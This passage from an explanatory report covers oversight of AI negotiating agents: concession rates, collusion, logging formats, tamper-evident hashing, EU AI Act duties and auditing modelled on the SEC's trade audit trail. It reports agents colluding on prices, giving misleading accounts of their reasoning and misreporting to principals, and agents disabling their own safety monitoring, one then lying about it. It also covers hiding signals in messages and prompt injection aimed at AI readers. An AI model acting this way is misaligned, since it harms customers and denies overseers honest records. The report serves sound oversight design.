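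Bergemann and colleagues found much larger differences. They measured the share of the surplus that each side took when a deal was possible. The buyer's average share ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. In the $60/$100 negotiation, those shares correspond to prices of about $95 and $75. Both prices are below the manufacturer's limit, so a check for breaches would flag neither.

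Calculating the share requires both sides' limits, which a real firm doesn't have. But a firm can measure how quickly its own agent gives ground. The Yale group divides each increase in the buyer's offer by the room the buyer had left:

concession rate = (new offer − previous offer) / (limit − previous offer)

If the manufacturer's agent raises its offer from $70 to $85 with a limit of $100, it gives up half of its remaining room in one step, a concession rate of 15/30, or 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.67 as a buyer and o3 averaged 0.47. Flash also reached a deal less often, in 86.4% of the negotiations where one was possible, compared with 98.0% for o3. These averages can't prove that fast concessions caused the poor results, but a manager who saw this pattern would have good reason to try another model.

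*The Automated but Risky Game* suggests that a weak agent can cost sellers more than buyers. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. When they sold to it, they received 7% to 14% less than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. Even a 2% overpayment comes to $1 million on purchases of $50 million.

A loss of that size is hard to detect without many records. Suppose prices for comparable parts typically differ from a known benchmark by about 10% for unrelated reasons. The average of 100 deals would be uncertain by about 1%, so a 2% disadvantage would be barely detectable. A firm with ten deals would have little chance of detecting it.

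An overseer who sees only an agent's average results can't tell whether it bargains as its principal would wish. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* that people and language models achieved similar gains in different ways. The models made cautious, conciliatory trades, while the people took more risks and cared more about fairness.

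### High prices without an agreement

Collusion between sellers' agents is different because it harms customers, and the agents may be doing exactly what their principals want. Such collusion can also happen without any conversation between the sellers.

Suppose two suppliers each make the part for $60 and sell 100 units a month between them. Competition would push the price down to about $62, but their agents both charge $80, so each supplier sells 50 units and makes $1,000 a month. If one agent cut its price to $78, its supplier could take the whole market and make $1,800 that month. But if the rival then dropped to $62 and both stayed there, each supplier would make $100 a month. The price cut gains $800 once and loses $900 in every later month. An agent that gives next month's profit at least 47% of the weight of this month's will do better by staying at $80. Each agent can work this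 out alone by watching the other's prices.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that pricing agents built on language models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly innocent changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and fear of a price war appears to have been part of the reason. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why this caused concern. Earlier pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors might exploit them, whereas language models can start from a few written instructions.

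The agents may also divide a market by product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) examines this practice with simulated firms. Prices might not match in such a case, so an overseer would look at who had stopped selling which products.

When agents can talk to each other, their messages sometimes contain an open agreement to collude, which would leave anyone who read them in little doubt about what was happening. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which agents agreed on minimum prices, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades, though nothing in their instructions suggested it. On the study's scale of illegality, 75% of games with Grok 4 and 32% of games with Claude Sonnet 4 scored at least 7. Anthropic also found collusion in its own experiments with groups of Claude agents.

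If the agents exchange no messages, an overseer might look for signs of collusion in their written reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They checked separately whether each model's reasoning accurately described how it set prices and what it intended. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate but gave a misleading account of how it set prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level. An overseer would therefore catch some collusion by reading the reasoning, but couldn't conclude from an accurate explanation that the price was competitive.

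It is uncertain how often any of this would happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real firms use different models with different instructions and information. In the example above, a supplier whose agent prioritizes this month's sales would cut the price. The agents in these studies also set prices for many customers, which is simpler than bargaining over one contract.

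The manufacturer would learn almost nothing from its own record. An $80 quote is well below its limit, and the supplier's agent may have been polite and truthful throughout. The evidence would come from comparing all the suppliers' prices with their costs or with prices in similar markets.

Price data can reveal effects of pricing software even without logs, as a study of German petrol stations shows. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how each station's prices moved. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The software was older than today's language models, and the study couldn't establish what the programs or their owners intended. A competition authority could use price data to decide which firms to investigate, then read those firms' instructions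 and messages to see whether anyone had asked for high prices or arranged them.

### More records than anyone can read

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only the outcomes. This may be true even at a firm that keeps every exchange, because reading them takes so long. If a careful reader needs ten minutes for each negotiation, reading 2,000 of them would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

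Software can check all 2,000 prices against their mandates in seconds, so people can read a sample for faults that take judgment to spot. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 negotiations contain a false report and the firm reads 100 at random. It has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only one negotiation contains a false report, the chance is 5%. Reading a random sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover a fault that an agent repeats, but it will probably miss a fault that occurs only once, even if that fault lost the firm a lot of money.

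A firm can improve its odds of finding a misreport by choosing which negotiations to read. It could start with the largest contracts, the prices closest to the limit and the cases in which the agent asked for approval, the stage at which many of the known misreports occurred. Another language model could read the rest, though it will make mistakes, including false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the honest negotiations, people would have to clear about 40 of them in each batch of 2,000, which is less than a day's work.

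## Deciding what to log and keeping the log trustworthy

An overseer can compare an agent's report with its messages only if someone arranged beforehand to store both and nobody has changed either since. Storing them takes few computing resources. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for AI agents, estimates that software needs about two milliseconds to create and sign an entry of up to about 2,000 bytes. If each of a firm's 2,000 negotiations produced 20 entries, logging them all would take about 80 seconds of computing and up to about 80 megabytes, plus space for the messages themselves. A firm has more reason to worry about the harm the wrong people could do with the stored material.

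### Which layers to keep

| Layer | Reason to keep it | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and approvals | Nobody can check the agent's authority without them | They contain the reservation price |
| Messages between the agents | They settle disputes about who offered what | They include the other firm's confidential terms |
| Reports to the principal | They are needed to detect misreporting | They also show what the manager knew, and when |
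| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software) | They show what it looked up, and whom else it contacted | They can sweep in personal data and rivals' quotes |
| Model version and settings | An auditor can rerun the negotiation | A counterparty could prepare for a known model |
| Written reasoning | It may show whether a false statement was a bluff or a mistake | It repeats the secrets in the mandate and may mislead |

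The mandate is the record the supplier would most like to steal, but an overseer can do little without it. The manufacturer can store it apart from the messages, under stricter access, so that a break-in at the message store doesn't expose the $100 limit. The manufacturer should keep the agent's exact instructions, not just the limit, because small changes in wording affected the prices that agents set in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiments.

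The log needs to record more about an approval than the fact that it was given. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many important failures, which arise when people and AI systems hand work to each other. If a manager approved $92, it is hard for an overseer to tell whether the manager was deceived or careless without knowing which terms were on the screen and whether the manager opened the messages. Managers may not welcome this logging, since it monitors them as well as their agents.

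Logging the model version, along with the mandate and everything the agent read, lets an auditor rerun the negotiation on the same model with one detail changed. Suppose the agent conceded quickly after reading that stocks would run out in three weeks. If it concedes just as quickly without that line, the shortage probably wasn't the cause. A model's replies vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to run both versions of the negotiation many times, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

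### Whether written reasoning is worth keeping

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what the model does, so an innocent explanation in the log is weak evidence of innocence. Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to accept loss-making deals and Lee and Park's pricing agents both showed this mismatch.

Logging an agent's reasoning could also make that reasoning less informative. If a developer trains an agent to avoid thoughts that auditors dislike, the agent may learn to write blander reasoning without changing how it bargains. Some vendors supply only a summary of the reasoning, or none. A firm's lawyers may also object to logging the reasoning, since a passage in which the agent considers lying to a supplier would look bad in court even if the agent then told the truth.

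An agent's reasoning still seems worth keeping for a limited time, under the same restrictions as the mandate. An auditor who finds "the supplier will never check this" in the reasoning has a good lead and can look for evidence in the messages and tool calls.

### Who should hold the log

If each firm keeps its own log, neither has to show anyone its mandate, and the two copies of the messages can be compared. However, each firm can edit its own copy. A joint log that both firms sign is better evidence of what the agents told each other, but it can't include the mandates and private reports without revealing each firm's limits.

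A marketplace that hosts the talks can record the messages without favoring the buyer or the seller. But if it earns a fee on each sale, it has an interest in deals being made, and its log would attract attackers because it would hold every trader's terms. The best arrangement is probably to keep the messages in a joint or marketplace log, and each side's mandate, reports and reasoning in that side's own log.

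The agent shouldn't be able to change the log, whoever holds it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent's record of itself can be useful but can't by itself prove anything to a third party. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the cause might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These agents weren't negotiating for anyone, but a negotiating agent may also damage a log without planning to deceive its principal, if it treats the log as an obstacle to finishing the job.

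One solution is a gateway, a separate program that every message must pass through. It logs each message before sending it, so if the logging fails, the message doesn't go out. The agent has no permission to alter the gateway or its files. Sharif's draft sorts deployments into five trust levels and recommends this kind of independent recording for the top three, while agents at the lowest two may keep their own logs. The draft also requires software to record a refusal or a request for human approval *before* the action. If an approval for $92 enters the log after the offer went out, the log doesn't show that the agent waited for it.

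### Three offers in a tamper-evident log

The gateway protects the log from the agent, but not from the people who run the gateway. A *tamper-evident log* makes later changes or deletions detectable. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one. Each entry's hash is calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

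Sharif's format uses a standard hash called SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. For a toy version that is easier to check by hand, let an entry's hash be the last three digits of 37 × (previous hash + price), starting from zero. The supplier asks for $92, then offers $84 for a two-year contract. The manufacturer's agent tells its manager that the supplier won't move, and offers $92.

| Entry | True log | Log with a false second offer |
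|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier asks for $92 | 37 × (0 + 92) = 3,404, so **404** | **404** |
| 2. Supplier offers $84 (false version: $92) | 37 × (404 + 84) = 18,056, so **056** | 37 × (404 + 92) = 18,352, so **352** |
| 3. Manufacturer offers $92 | 37 × (56 + 92) = 5,476, so **476** | 37 × (352 + 92) = 16,428, so **428** |

When the talks end, the manufacturer's system deposits the final hash, 476, with a third party such as a timestamping service. Months later, somebody at the manufacturer changes $84 to $92 to hide the missed offer. If they change only the price, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 352 where the log has 056. If they also recalculate the later hashes, the log is consistent again, but its final hash is now 428, which doesn't match the 476 held by the third party.

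The toy hash is easy to defeat, because changing $84 to $1,084 leaves the last three digits the same. Nobody knows a practical way to alter data without changing its SHA-256 hash.

Digital signatures add a second protection. The gateway signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who breaks into the store can't sign a changed entry, but the manufacturer can, because it owns the key. If the supplier also signs its own offers, the manufacturer can't forge the supplier's signature on a false $92 offer. The manufacturer could still copy the supplier's genuine $92 offer from the first entry, so each signed message needs a unique number. Sharif's format has an optional field for this number.

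Now suppose that the $84 offer never entered the log. The log has two entries, both for $92, and the second has the hash 352, the last three digits of 37 × (404 + 92). The system deposits 352, and every later check succeeds. The chain can show that nobody has changed the log since the deposit, but not that the log was complete or true to begin with. Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite it before the deposit. In long negotiations, frequent deposits shorten the time in which they can do so.

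A hash also may not hide a short message. To protect privacy, Sharif's entries contain hashes of the messages and reasoning instead of the text, which a firm must keep elsewhere if it wants an auditor to read it. If the text is only a price, an outsider could hash every whole-dollar figure up to $1,000 and see which one matches, so Sharif is too optimistic in writing that nobody can recover the content from its hash. The firm can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

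Privacy law may also require a firm to delete an entry. Sharif's format then replaces it with a marker containing the entry's hash. If the supplier has kept an exact copy of the entry, an auditor can still use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

### Signs that a log has failed

A gap in the sequence of log entries is the easiest failure to spot. Sharif's format requires software that restarts after a crash to insert an entry about the gap, and it treats a session without a closing entry as a fault. Most gaps will have ordinary explanations, but an overseer should be more suspicious if the crashes cluster around large contracts or requests for approval.

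The two sides' logs may also disagree. If the supplier's log contains the $84 offer and the manufacturer's doesn't, the network may have lost the message, or somebody may have left it out of the log. If the manufacturer's gateway automatically signs a receipt for every message, the supplier can use the receipt to show that the offer arrived. Without one, the supplier's signature proves only that the supplier wrote the offer at some point.

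When agents move their talk to an unlogged channel, they leave fainter traces. A price may jump with no argument before it in the log, or an agent may write "as we discussed" when the log has no such discussion. The tool calls may show that the agent sent an email during a pause. A firm can block most of these routes by letting the agent reach the counterparty only through the gateway. But it can't stop two managers from agreeing on a price by phone, and their logs would still match perfectly. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge a similar limit in their design, which doesn't solve cases where all the operators collude or an outside service refuses to record what happened.

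A complete log may still be unreadable. Two agents that deal with each other often might shorten their messages to codes that no person can follow. A firm can test for this by showing the messages to somebody who wasn't involved, or to a different model, and asking what each side offered and why the other gave way. If they often can't answer, the log is of little use to an overseer, even if nobody has tampered with it. Requiring plain language would help, but agents can also hide signals in ordinary sentences.

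### The proposals for a common format

If the manufacturer and the supplier use different log formats, an auditor will struggle to compare their records. Several engineers proposed common formats in 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Their proposals are *Internet-Drafts*, working documents that expire after six months unless somebody renews them. The IETF doesn't endorse a proposal by publishing it as a draft.

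The current version of Sharif's draft dates from August 19, 2026 and expires on February 19, 2027. Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, updated theirs on September 7. It expires on March 11, 2027 and has no formal standing in the IETF. Sharif specifies the fields of each entry in detail, while Kühlewind and Birkholz describe how records from different organizations should fit together. They propose four types:

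- *interaction records*, for instructions, approvals and conversations, including those between agents;
- *action records*, for what the agent did to an outside system, written where the action took effect;
- *delegation records*, for the authority that one party passed to another;
- *authorization transition records*, for each change in what the agent may do.

If the manager raised the agent's ceiling from $85 to $92 during the talks, that change would be an authorization transition. An auditor who read these records in order could see what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

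In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Each agent's log may look reasonable on its own, so finding out which agent went wrong requires linking the three logs. To make this possible, the draft proposes that a shared identifier travel with the request.

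The identifier and the information that travels with it can weaken a bargainer's position by revealing who took part earlier and how large the operation is. A supplier might infer that three departments had already approved the purchase, and hold out for more. The draft suggests replacing the chain of names with an opaque code when the request leaves the organization.

A third draft, IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the log's operator, rather than the agent, sign the entries so that the agent can't forge its own trail. It is too early to say which design will last. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an IETF session toward forming a working group, but the IETF declined on July 6, 2026. For now, a firm that wants logs its suppliers can use will have to agree on a format with them.

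### What the EU AI Act requires

Sharif presents the draft partly as a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but the draft is an unreliable guide to that law. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed them in July. The draft also wrongly describes Article 12 as imposing a duty to follow recognized standards.

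The duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems and come from three articles:

- Article 12 requires that such systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article's only detailed list of contents is for certain biometric systems, so it wouldn't tell a firm whether to keep mandates or reasoning.
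- Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires *providers*, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places a similar six-month duty on *deployers*, the organizations that use the systems.

Under the 2026 regulation, all three will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

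Six months is short for a supply contract that comes up for renewal after a year. If a vendor hosts the agent, the manufacturer may have no logs "under their control" and would need a contract that gives it a copy.

An agent that buys parts from a supplier is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review summarizes, and ordinary purchasing isn't among them. But an agent that negotiates pay with job applicants, or loan terms based on a borrower's credit score, could well fall into a listed area.

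The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, offer some help with such cases. The law firm Gowling WLG stresses that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider must describe consistently in all its materials. A vendor therefore can't advertise an agent for salary talks and describe it in the manual as a general office tool. According to another firm, Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't change the classification under the draft guidelines, so a high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a manager approves every offer.

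The AI Act leaves the decision about logging most commercial bargaining to the firms, but other laws may limit their choice. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention American accounting rules and European payment rules that require firms to be able to show who authorized a transaction. A log that contains only the $92 payment wouldn't show whether the manager had approved it.

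## Giving access to auditors only

If nobody outside the purchasing department may read the log, the manufacturer's $100 limit stays secret, but suppliers and shareholders have to trust the department's account of what its agent did. Auditor-only access lets them rely on an independent examiner's findings instead. Firms would have to agree on the details of this access before the first negotiation, because afterwards each side will know which rules would favor it.

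### Running an audit

The manufacturer could hire an auditor itself. That is enough if it only wants to know whether its agent followed instructions, but the supplier has little reason to trust an auditor paid by its customer. The two firms could instead appoint one jointly, or a marketplace could make audits a condition of trading there. Checking for collusion requires records from several firms, which probably only a regulator can demand. For ordinary contracts, a sensible arrangement would be to choose the auditor at random from a list both sides accept and pay the fee from a small charge on every contract.

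Three kinds of event could open a record:

- **A random draw.** Neither the agent nor its owner can predict which negotiations the auditor will read.
- **A complaint.** The supplier may suspect that the buyer's agent invented a rival quote, which only the buyer's private log can settle.
- **A threshold.** The auditor reads every contract above $1 million, say, or every deal within 5% of the agent's limit.

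Managers who know the threshold can split a large contract to stay below it, so the random draw has to cover small contracts too. A supplier could also abuse complaints to try to learn something about the buyer.

Even a short finding can reveal a secret. Suppose the firms sign at $92. If the auditor tells the supplier that the price was within the manufacturer's mandate, the supplier learns only that the limit was at least $92, which it could already infer from the signed price. If the auditor adds that there was $8 to spare, the supplier can work out that the limit was $100. The auditor should therefore give the supplier a yes or no on the specific complaint, the manufacturer the full finding, and the public only yearly totals. The rules should also specify whether an auditor who finds price-fixing may report it to the competition authority.

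The manufacturer needs a chance to contest the finding before anyone else sees it. It might show that the auditor used an old version of the mandate, or that "I can't go above $70" counts as an ordinary bluff under the agreed rules. It could ask for a second reader or a rerun of the negotiation. The agent's vendor may want to reply as well, since it could lose customers over a fault caused by a vague mandate. But neither should be able to choose which records the auditor reads or postpone the finding indefinitely.

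### How many records to read

Suppose a share *f* of the records contains a fault, and the auditor recognizes every fault in the records it reads. The chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one fault, that figure must be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of records with a fault | Records to read | Time at ten minutes each |
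|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 20 | 3 hours |
| 5.5% | 53 | 9 hours |
| 0.9% | 332 | 55 hours |

The two higher rates come from Pan and colleagues, who found them for misconduct toward users and toward counterparties when the user took an active part. The lowest rate could be that of a much better agent.

Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same answers. The shortcut also works in reverse, so an auditor who reads 100 records and finds no fault can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an auditor needs to read few more records at a big firm than at a small one.

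An auditor who notices only 70% of faults must read 77 records instead of 53 at the middle rate. A sample large enough to find a fault may also be too small to measure how common faults are. If 53 records contain exactly one fault, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%, which is too wide a range for comparing two vendors.

### Letting an AI reader go first

Suppose a language model screens 10,000 records for a human auditor, catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

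| Share with a fault | Correct flags | False alarms | Faults missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 1,287 | 171 | 143 | 88% |
| 5.5% | 495 | 189 | 55 | 72% |
| 0.9% | 81 | 198 | 9 | 29% |

The AI reader is equally good in all three cases. At the lowest rate, most of its flags are wrong because there are 9,910 sound records it could wrongly flag and only 90 faulty ones to find. If a firm penalized its vendor for every flag, most of the penalties would be for honest negotiations.

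Screening still saves a lot of work. At the lowest rate, a person would spend about 47 hours on the 279 flagged records, compared with 1,667 hours on all 10,000. The person would confirm 81 faults, far more than a random sample of the same size would contain.

The auditor also needs to know how many faults the AI reader misses. At the middle rate, 55 faults remain among 9,316 unflagged records, and a person would have to read about 506 of those records for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. It takes less work to plant, say, 50 records with invented faults and count how many the AI reader flags, although invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

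Using a model as a reader brings its own risks. If the same model negotiated, it may accept the same bad excuses. An agent's message could also contain instructions aimed at the model reading it. And if the model runs on a vendor's servers, the firm is sending the mandates to a vendor it may not have meant to trust with them.

### Proving that an offer was within the limit

Some checks don't require anyone to read the mandate. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

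A simple version needs only the hashes used in tamper-evident logs. Before the talks, the manufacturer's gateway picks a long random number, hashes it 100 times, once for each dollar of the limit, and gives the auditor the result. When the agent offers $92, the gateway sends the auditor the value after 8 hashes. The auditor hashes this value 92 more times and gets the result it already has, which shows that the limit is at least $92. It can't tell how many hashes came before, so it doesn't learn that the limit is $100. To justify an offer of $105, the gateway would need a value from five steps before the random number, and nobody knows a practical way to run a hash backward.

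*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a more flexible kind of proof. Every offer includes a proof that the price lies between the sender's private minimum and maximum. Producing it takes 80 milliseconds on a fast device. Before negotiating, the two agents also jointly compute whether their ranges overlap, without learning anything else. When this check was removed, the success rate fell by 8 percentage points because agents wasted time on impossible deals.

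A dishonest supplier could use the overlap check to narrow down the buyer's limit by starting new talks with a different false minimum each time. Six answers are enough to identify one whole-dollar figure among 64, so the buyer should limit how often a supplier may run the check.

The offers can also reveal the limit. Suppose the manufacturer's agent offers $70, then $85, then $92.50. The second increase is half the first, and a supplier who expects the pattern to continue can work out that the offers are approaching $100. Roy and Singh acknowledge that concession patterns and response times can reveal a limit despite the proofs. They suggest randomizing both, but leave this to future work. They have tested the system only in controlled scenarios built from public data on insurance costs and shipment prices.

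Such a proof replaces only the simplest of an auditor's checks, and only if the firm fixed its limit beforehand. It can't show that the agent's report to its manager was true or that a rival quote existed.

### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner look inside. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses one to solve a problem that inventors face. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

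In this model, the buyer and seller each send an agent into the protected environment, the buyer's with a budget and the seller's with the invention. The agents examine the invention and bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If not, it deletes the session. For an invention worth $100,000 with the buyer's help and $40,000 without it, the model predicts a price of $70,000, which leaves each side $30,000 better off than no deal.

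*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) gives language models the role of seller. Each model receives instructions that describe this kind of environment and must decide which technical information to disclose.

In the supply negotiation, the same hardware could hold both the $60 and $100 limits and release only a price. It could also run a mediator, which came close to the maximum gains in Erdogan and colleagues' tests when it had exact values. But deleting the session would leave an auditor with nothing to read. The hardware could encrypt the record before deleting the session, so that only the auditor could read it, but then the inventor would have to trust the auditor as well as the hardware. The hardware can certify which program ran, but that is little evidence that a language model inside it bargained well or honestly.

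Stephenson and colleagues admit that people periodically hack such hardware. They propose splitting the secret among several providers so that a thief would need shares from *k* of them. Suppose each provider that joins a theft has a probability *p* of detection, and all the colluders pay a penalty *C* if any one is caught. The chance that nobody notices is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and each colluder's share of a secret worth *ω* is *ω/k*. The theft doesn't pay if

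(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *ω/k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] × *C*

The paper prints an intermediate step inconsistently, but its final formula matches this one. With *p* at 30% and *C* at $1 million, a single provider is safe for secrets worth up to about $430,000. If a thief needs three providers, the limit rises to about $5.7 million. The calculation assumes that fines deter the attacker, which is doubtful for a foreign intelligence service, and that one flaw doesn't open all the providers' hardware.

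Splitting a key is also useful without special hardware. Suppose the key to the stored mandate is 42. The manufacturer's system draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by a random amount, say 5, at every step. It gives the first point, 47, to the manufacturer, the second, 52, to the auditor and the third, 57, to an arbitrator. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find where it starts, while one point alone fits lines with many different starts. The auditor therefore needs the manufacturer's or the arbitrator's point to read the mandate, and the manufacturer can't block an audit that the arbitrator approves. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

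Split keys are the most mature of these aids and the easiest to add to an existing log. Proofs about price limits work in prototypes. The sealed negotiation in *NDAI Agreements* is a theoretical model, so a firm that relied on it today would take a considerable risk.

### The audit trail for American securities trading

Regulators already run something like auditor-only access on a large scale. The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders for shares and options across American markets. According to the reporter Gillison, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required it in 2012 in response to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

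The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes a central system to which brokers and exchanges report when an order originates, where they route it, and whether someone changes, cancels or executes it. Each reporter uses its own identifier for the order, and the system links these identifiers into a single history. Regulators use this history to investigate schemes such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. An older system, the "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it omits the canceled orders, just as a signed contract omits the offers that came before it.

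Staff at the SEC and at the exchanges' regulatory arms may read the trail for oversight, but nobody may use it in private lawsuits, and exchanges may use only the data they reported themselves for commercial purposes. Gillison reports that more than 200 SEC staff had access in 2024. The American Securities Association, a trade group that opposes the trail, points out that the system must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users. That is a capacity requirement, not a count of actual readers, but it allows for much wider access than one examiner reading one file.

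The trail no longer contains customers' names. A coded identifier lets regulators follow one customer's trading across brokers, and they must request the name separately if they need it. An auditor of AI agents could do the same, reading messages labelled with a code and asking for names or the mandate only after finding something suspicious. But those requests can expose personal data too. One industry commenter told the SEC that the answer to a single blue-sheet request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

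The trail has cost far more than forecast. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After efforts to save money, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. One reason for the overrun is that the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while its designers had planned for 14.6 trillion records a year. The cost per million events is still only a dollar or two.

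The trail has a large gap as a precedent for bargaining, because it leaves out tentative offers of the kind that matter most in a negotiation. In January 2026 the SEC let firms stop reporting electronic replies to requests for quotes if the replying firm would still have to act before a trade could happen. It decided that the information wasn't worth the difficulty and cost of collecting it. Spoken offers on exchange floors are also exempt until July 2030. The cost argument is weaker for AI agents, whose offers already exist as text, but the decision suggests that regulators may have little use for some of the messages they could collect.

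### Capture and leaks

An auditor may become too friendly with the people who pay or supervise it. The securities trail is an imperfect test of this worry, because the exchanges that run it are also businesses that the SEC supervises. Each exchange has one vote on the trail's operating committee, so a group that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA, which regulates alongside the exchanges, complained to the SEC that four groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry's main trade association, SIFMA, blames faulty governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns.

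These complaints about money and control don't show that the exchanges hid any wrongdoing, but they are a reason not to let the largest traders on a marketplace choose its auditor. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would give up control, and that the public may comment until January 25, 2027. The change would make the auditor independent of the exchanges' votes, but it would also mean relying on a single agency. Private firms could get some of the same independence by rotating auditors and having a second one reread a few cases.

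The same proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. An auditor comparing two firms' negotiation logs also needs the firms' clocks to be synchronized, though less precisely, to tell whether an approval came before an offer.

A central store is also an attractive target. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association calling the Consolidated Audit Trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In a letter, the association described the trail as a vulnerability "waiting to be exploited". Peirce (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, called it "perilous to privacy".

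Critics of the trail cite a leak by an insider. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the association used a watchdog's report on leaked SEC case files to argue against the trail. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington planted a tracking device on every American investor* says a former SEC employee had improperly accessed and shared investigative information. Since the leak involved case files, it doesn't show that the trail itself is insecure, but it does show that encryption and passwords are little help against somebody with permission to read the data.

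The trail has many of the usual protections, including role-based access, encryption and logs of who reads what. The SEC still asked the public how to stop a regulator from using it to monitor someone out of personal, competitive or political animus. This risk is another reason to leave each negotiating firm's mandates in its own log. The auditor can inspect the few it needs on the firm's premises, with a second key-holder's consent. A thief would have to break into firms one at a time.

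### Who checks the auditor

If only the auditor can read the records, outsiders can't tell a careful audit from a lazy one. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* similarly objects to the SEC's use of trail data in major rulemakings, because the firms that must obey a new rule can't rerun an analysis based on records they aren't allowed to see. SIFMA's members have an interest in resisting new rules, but that doesn't make the objection less valid.

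An auditor can publish how many records it opened and why, how many faults it confirmed, how often firms contested its findings and won, and how many planted faults it caught, all without exposing anyone's limit. A low fault count is much more meaningful from an auditor that caught 45 of 50 planted faults than from one that never ran the test. The SEC has asked whether it should publish how many people use the trail and for what purposes, and whether it should release grouped data when it makes rules. Even totals can identify a firm, however. If a marketplace has only two steel buyers and reports one breach between them, each buyer knows whether the other was at fault.

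### Whether an audit changes the bargaining

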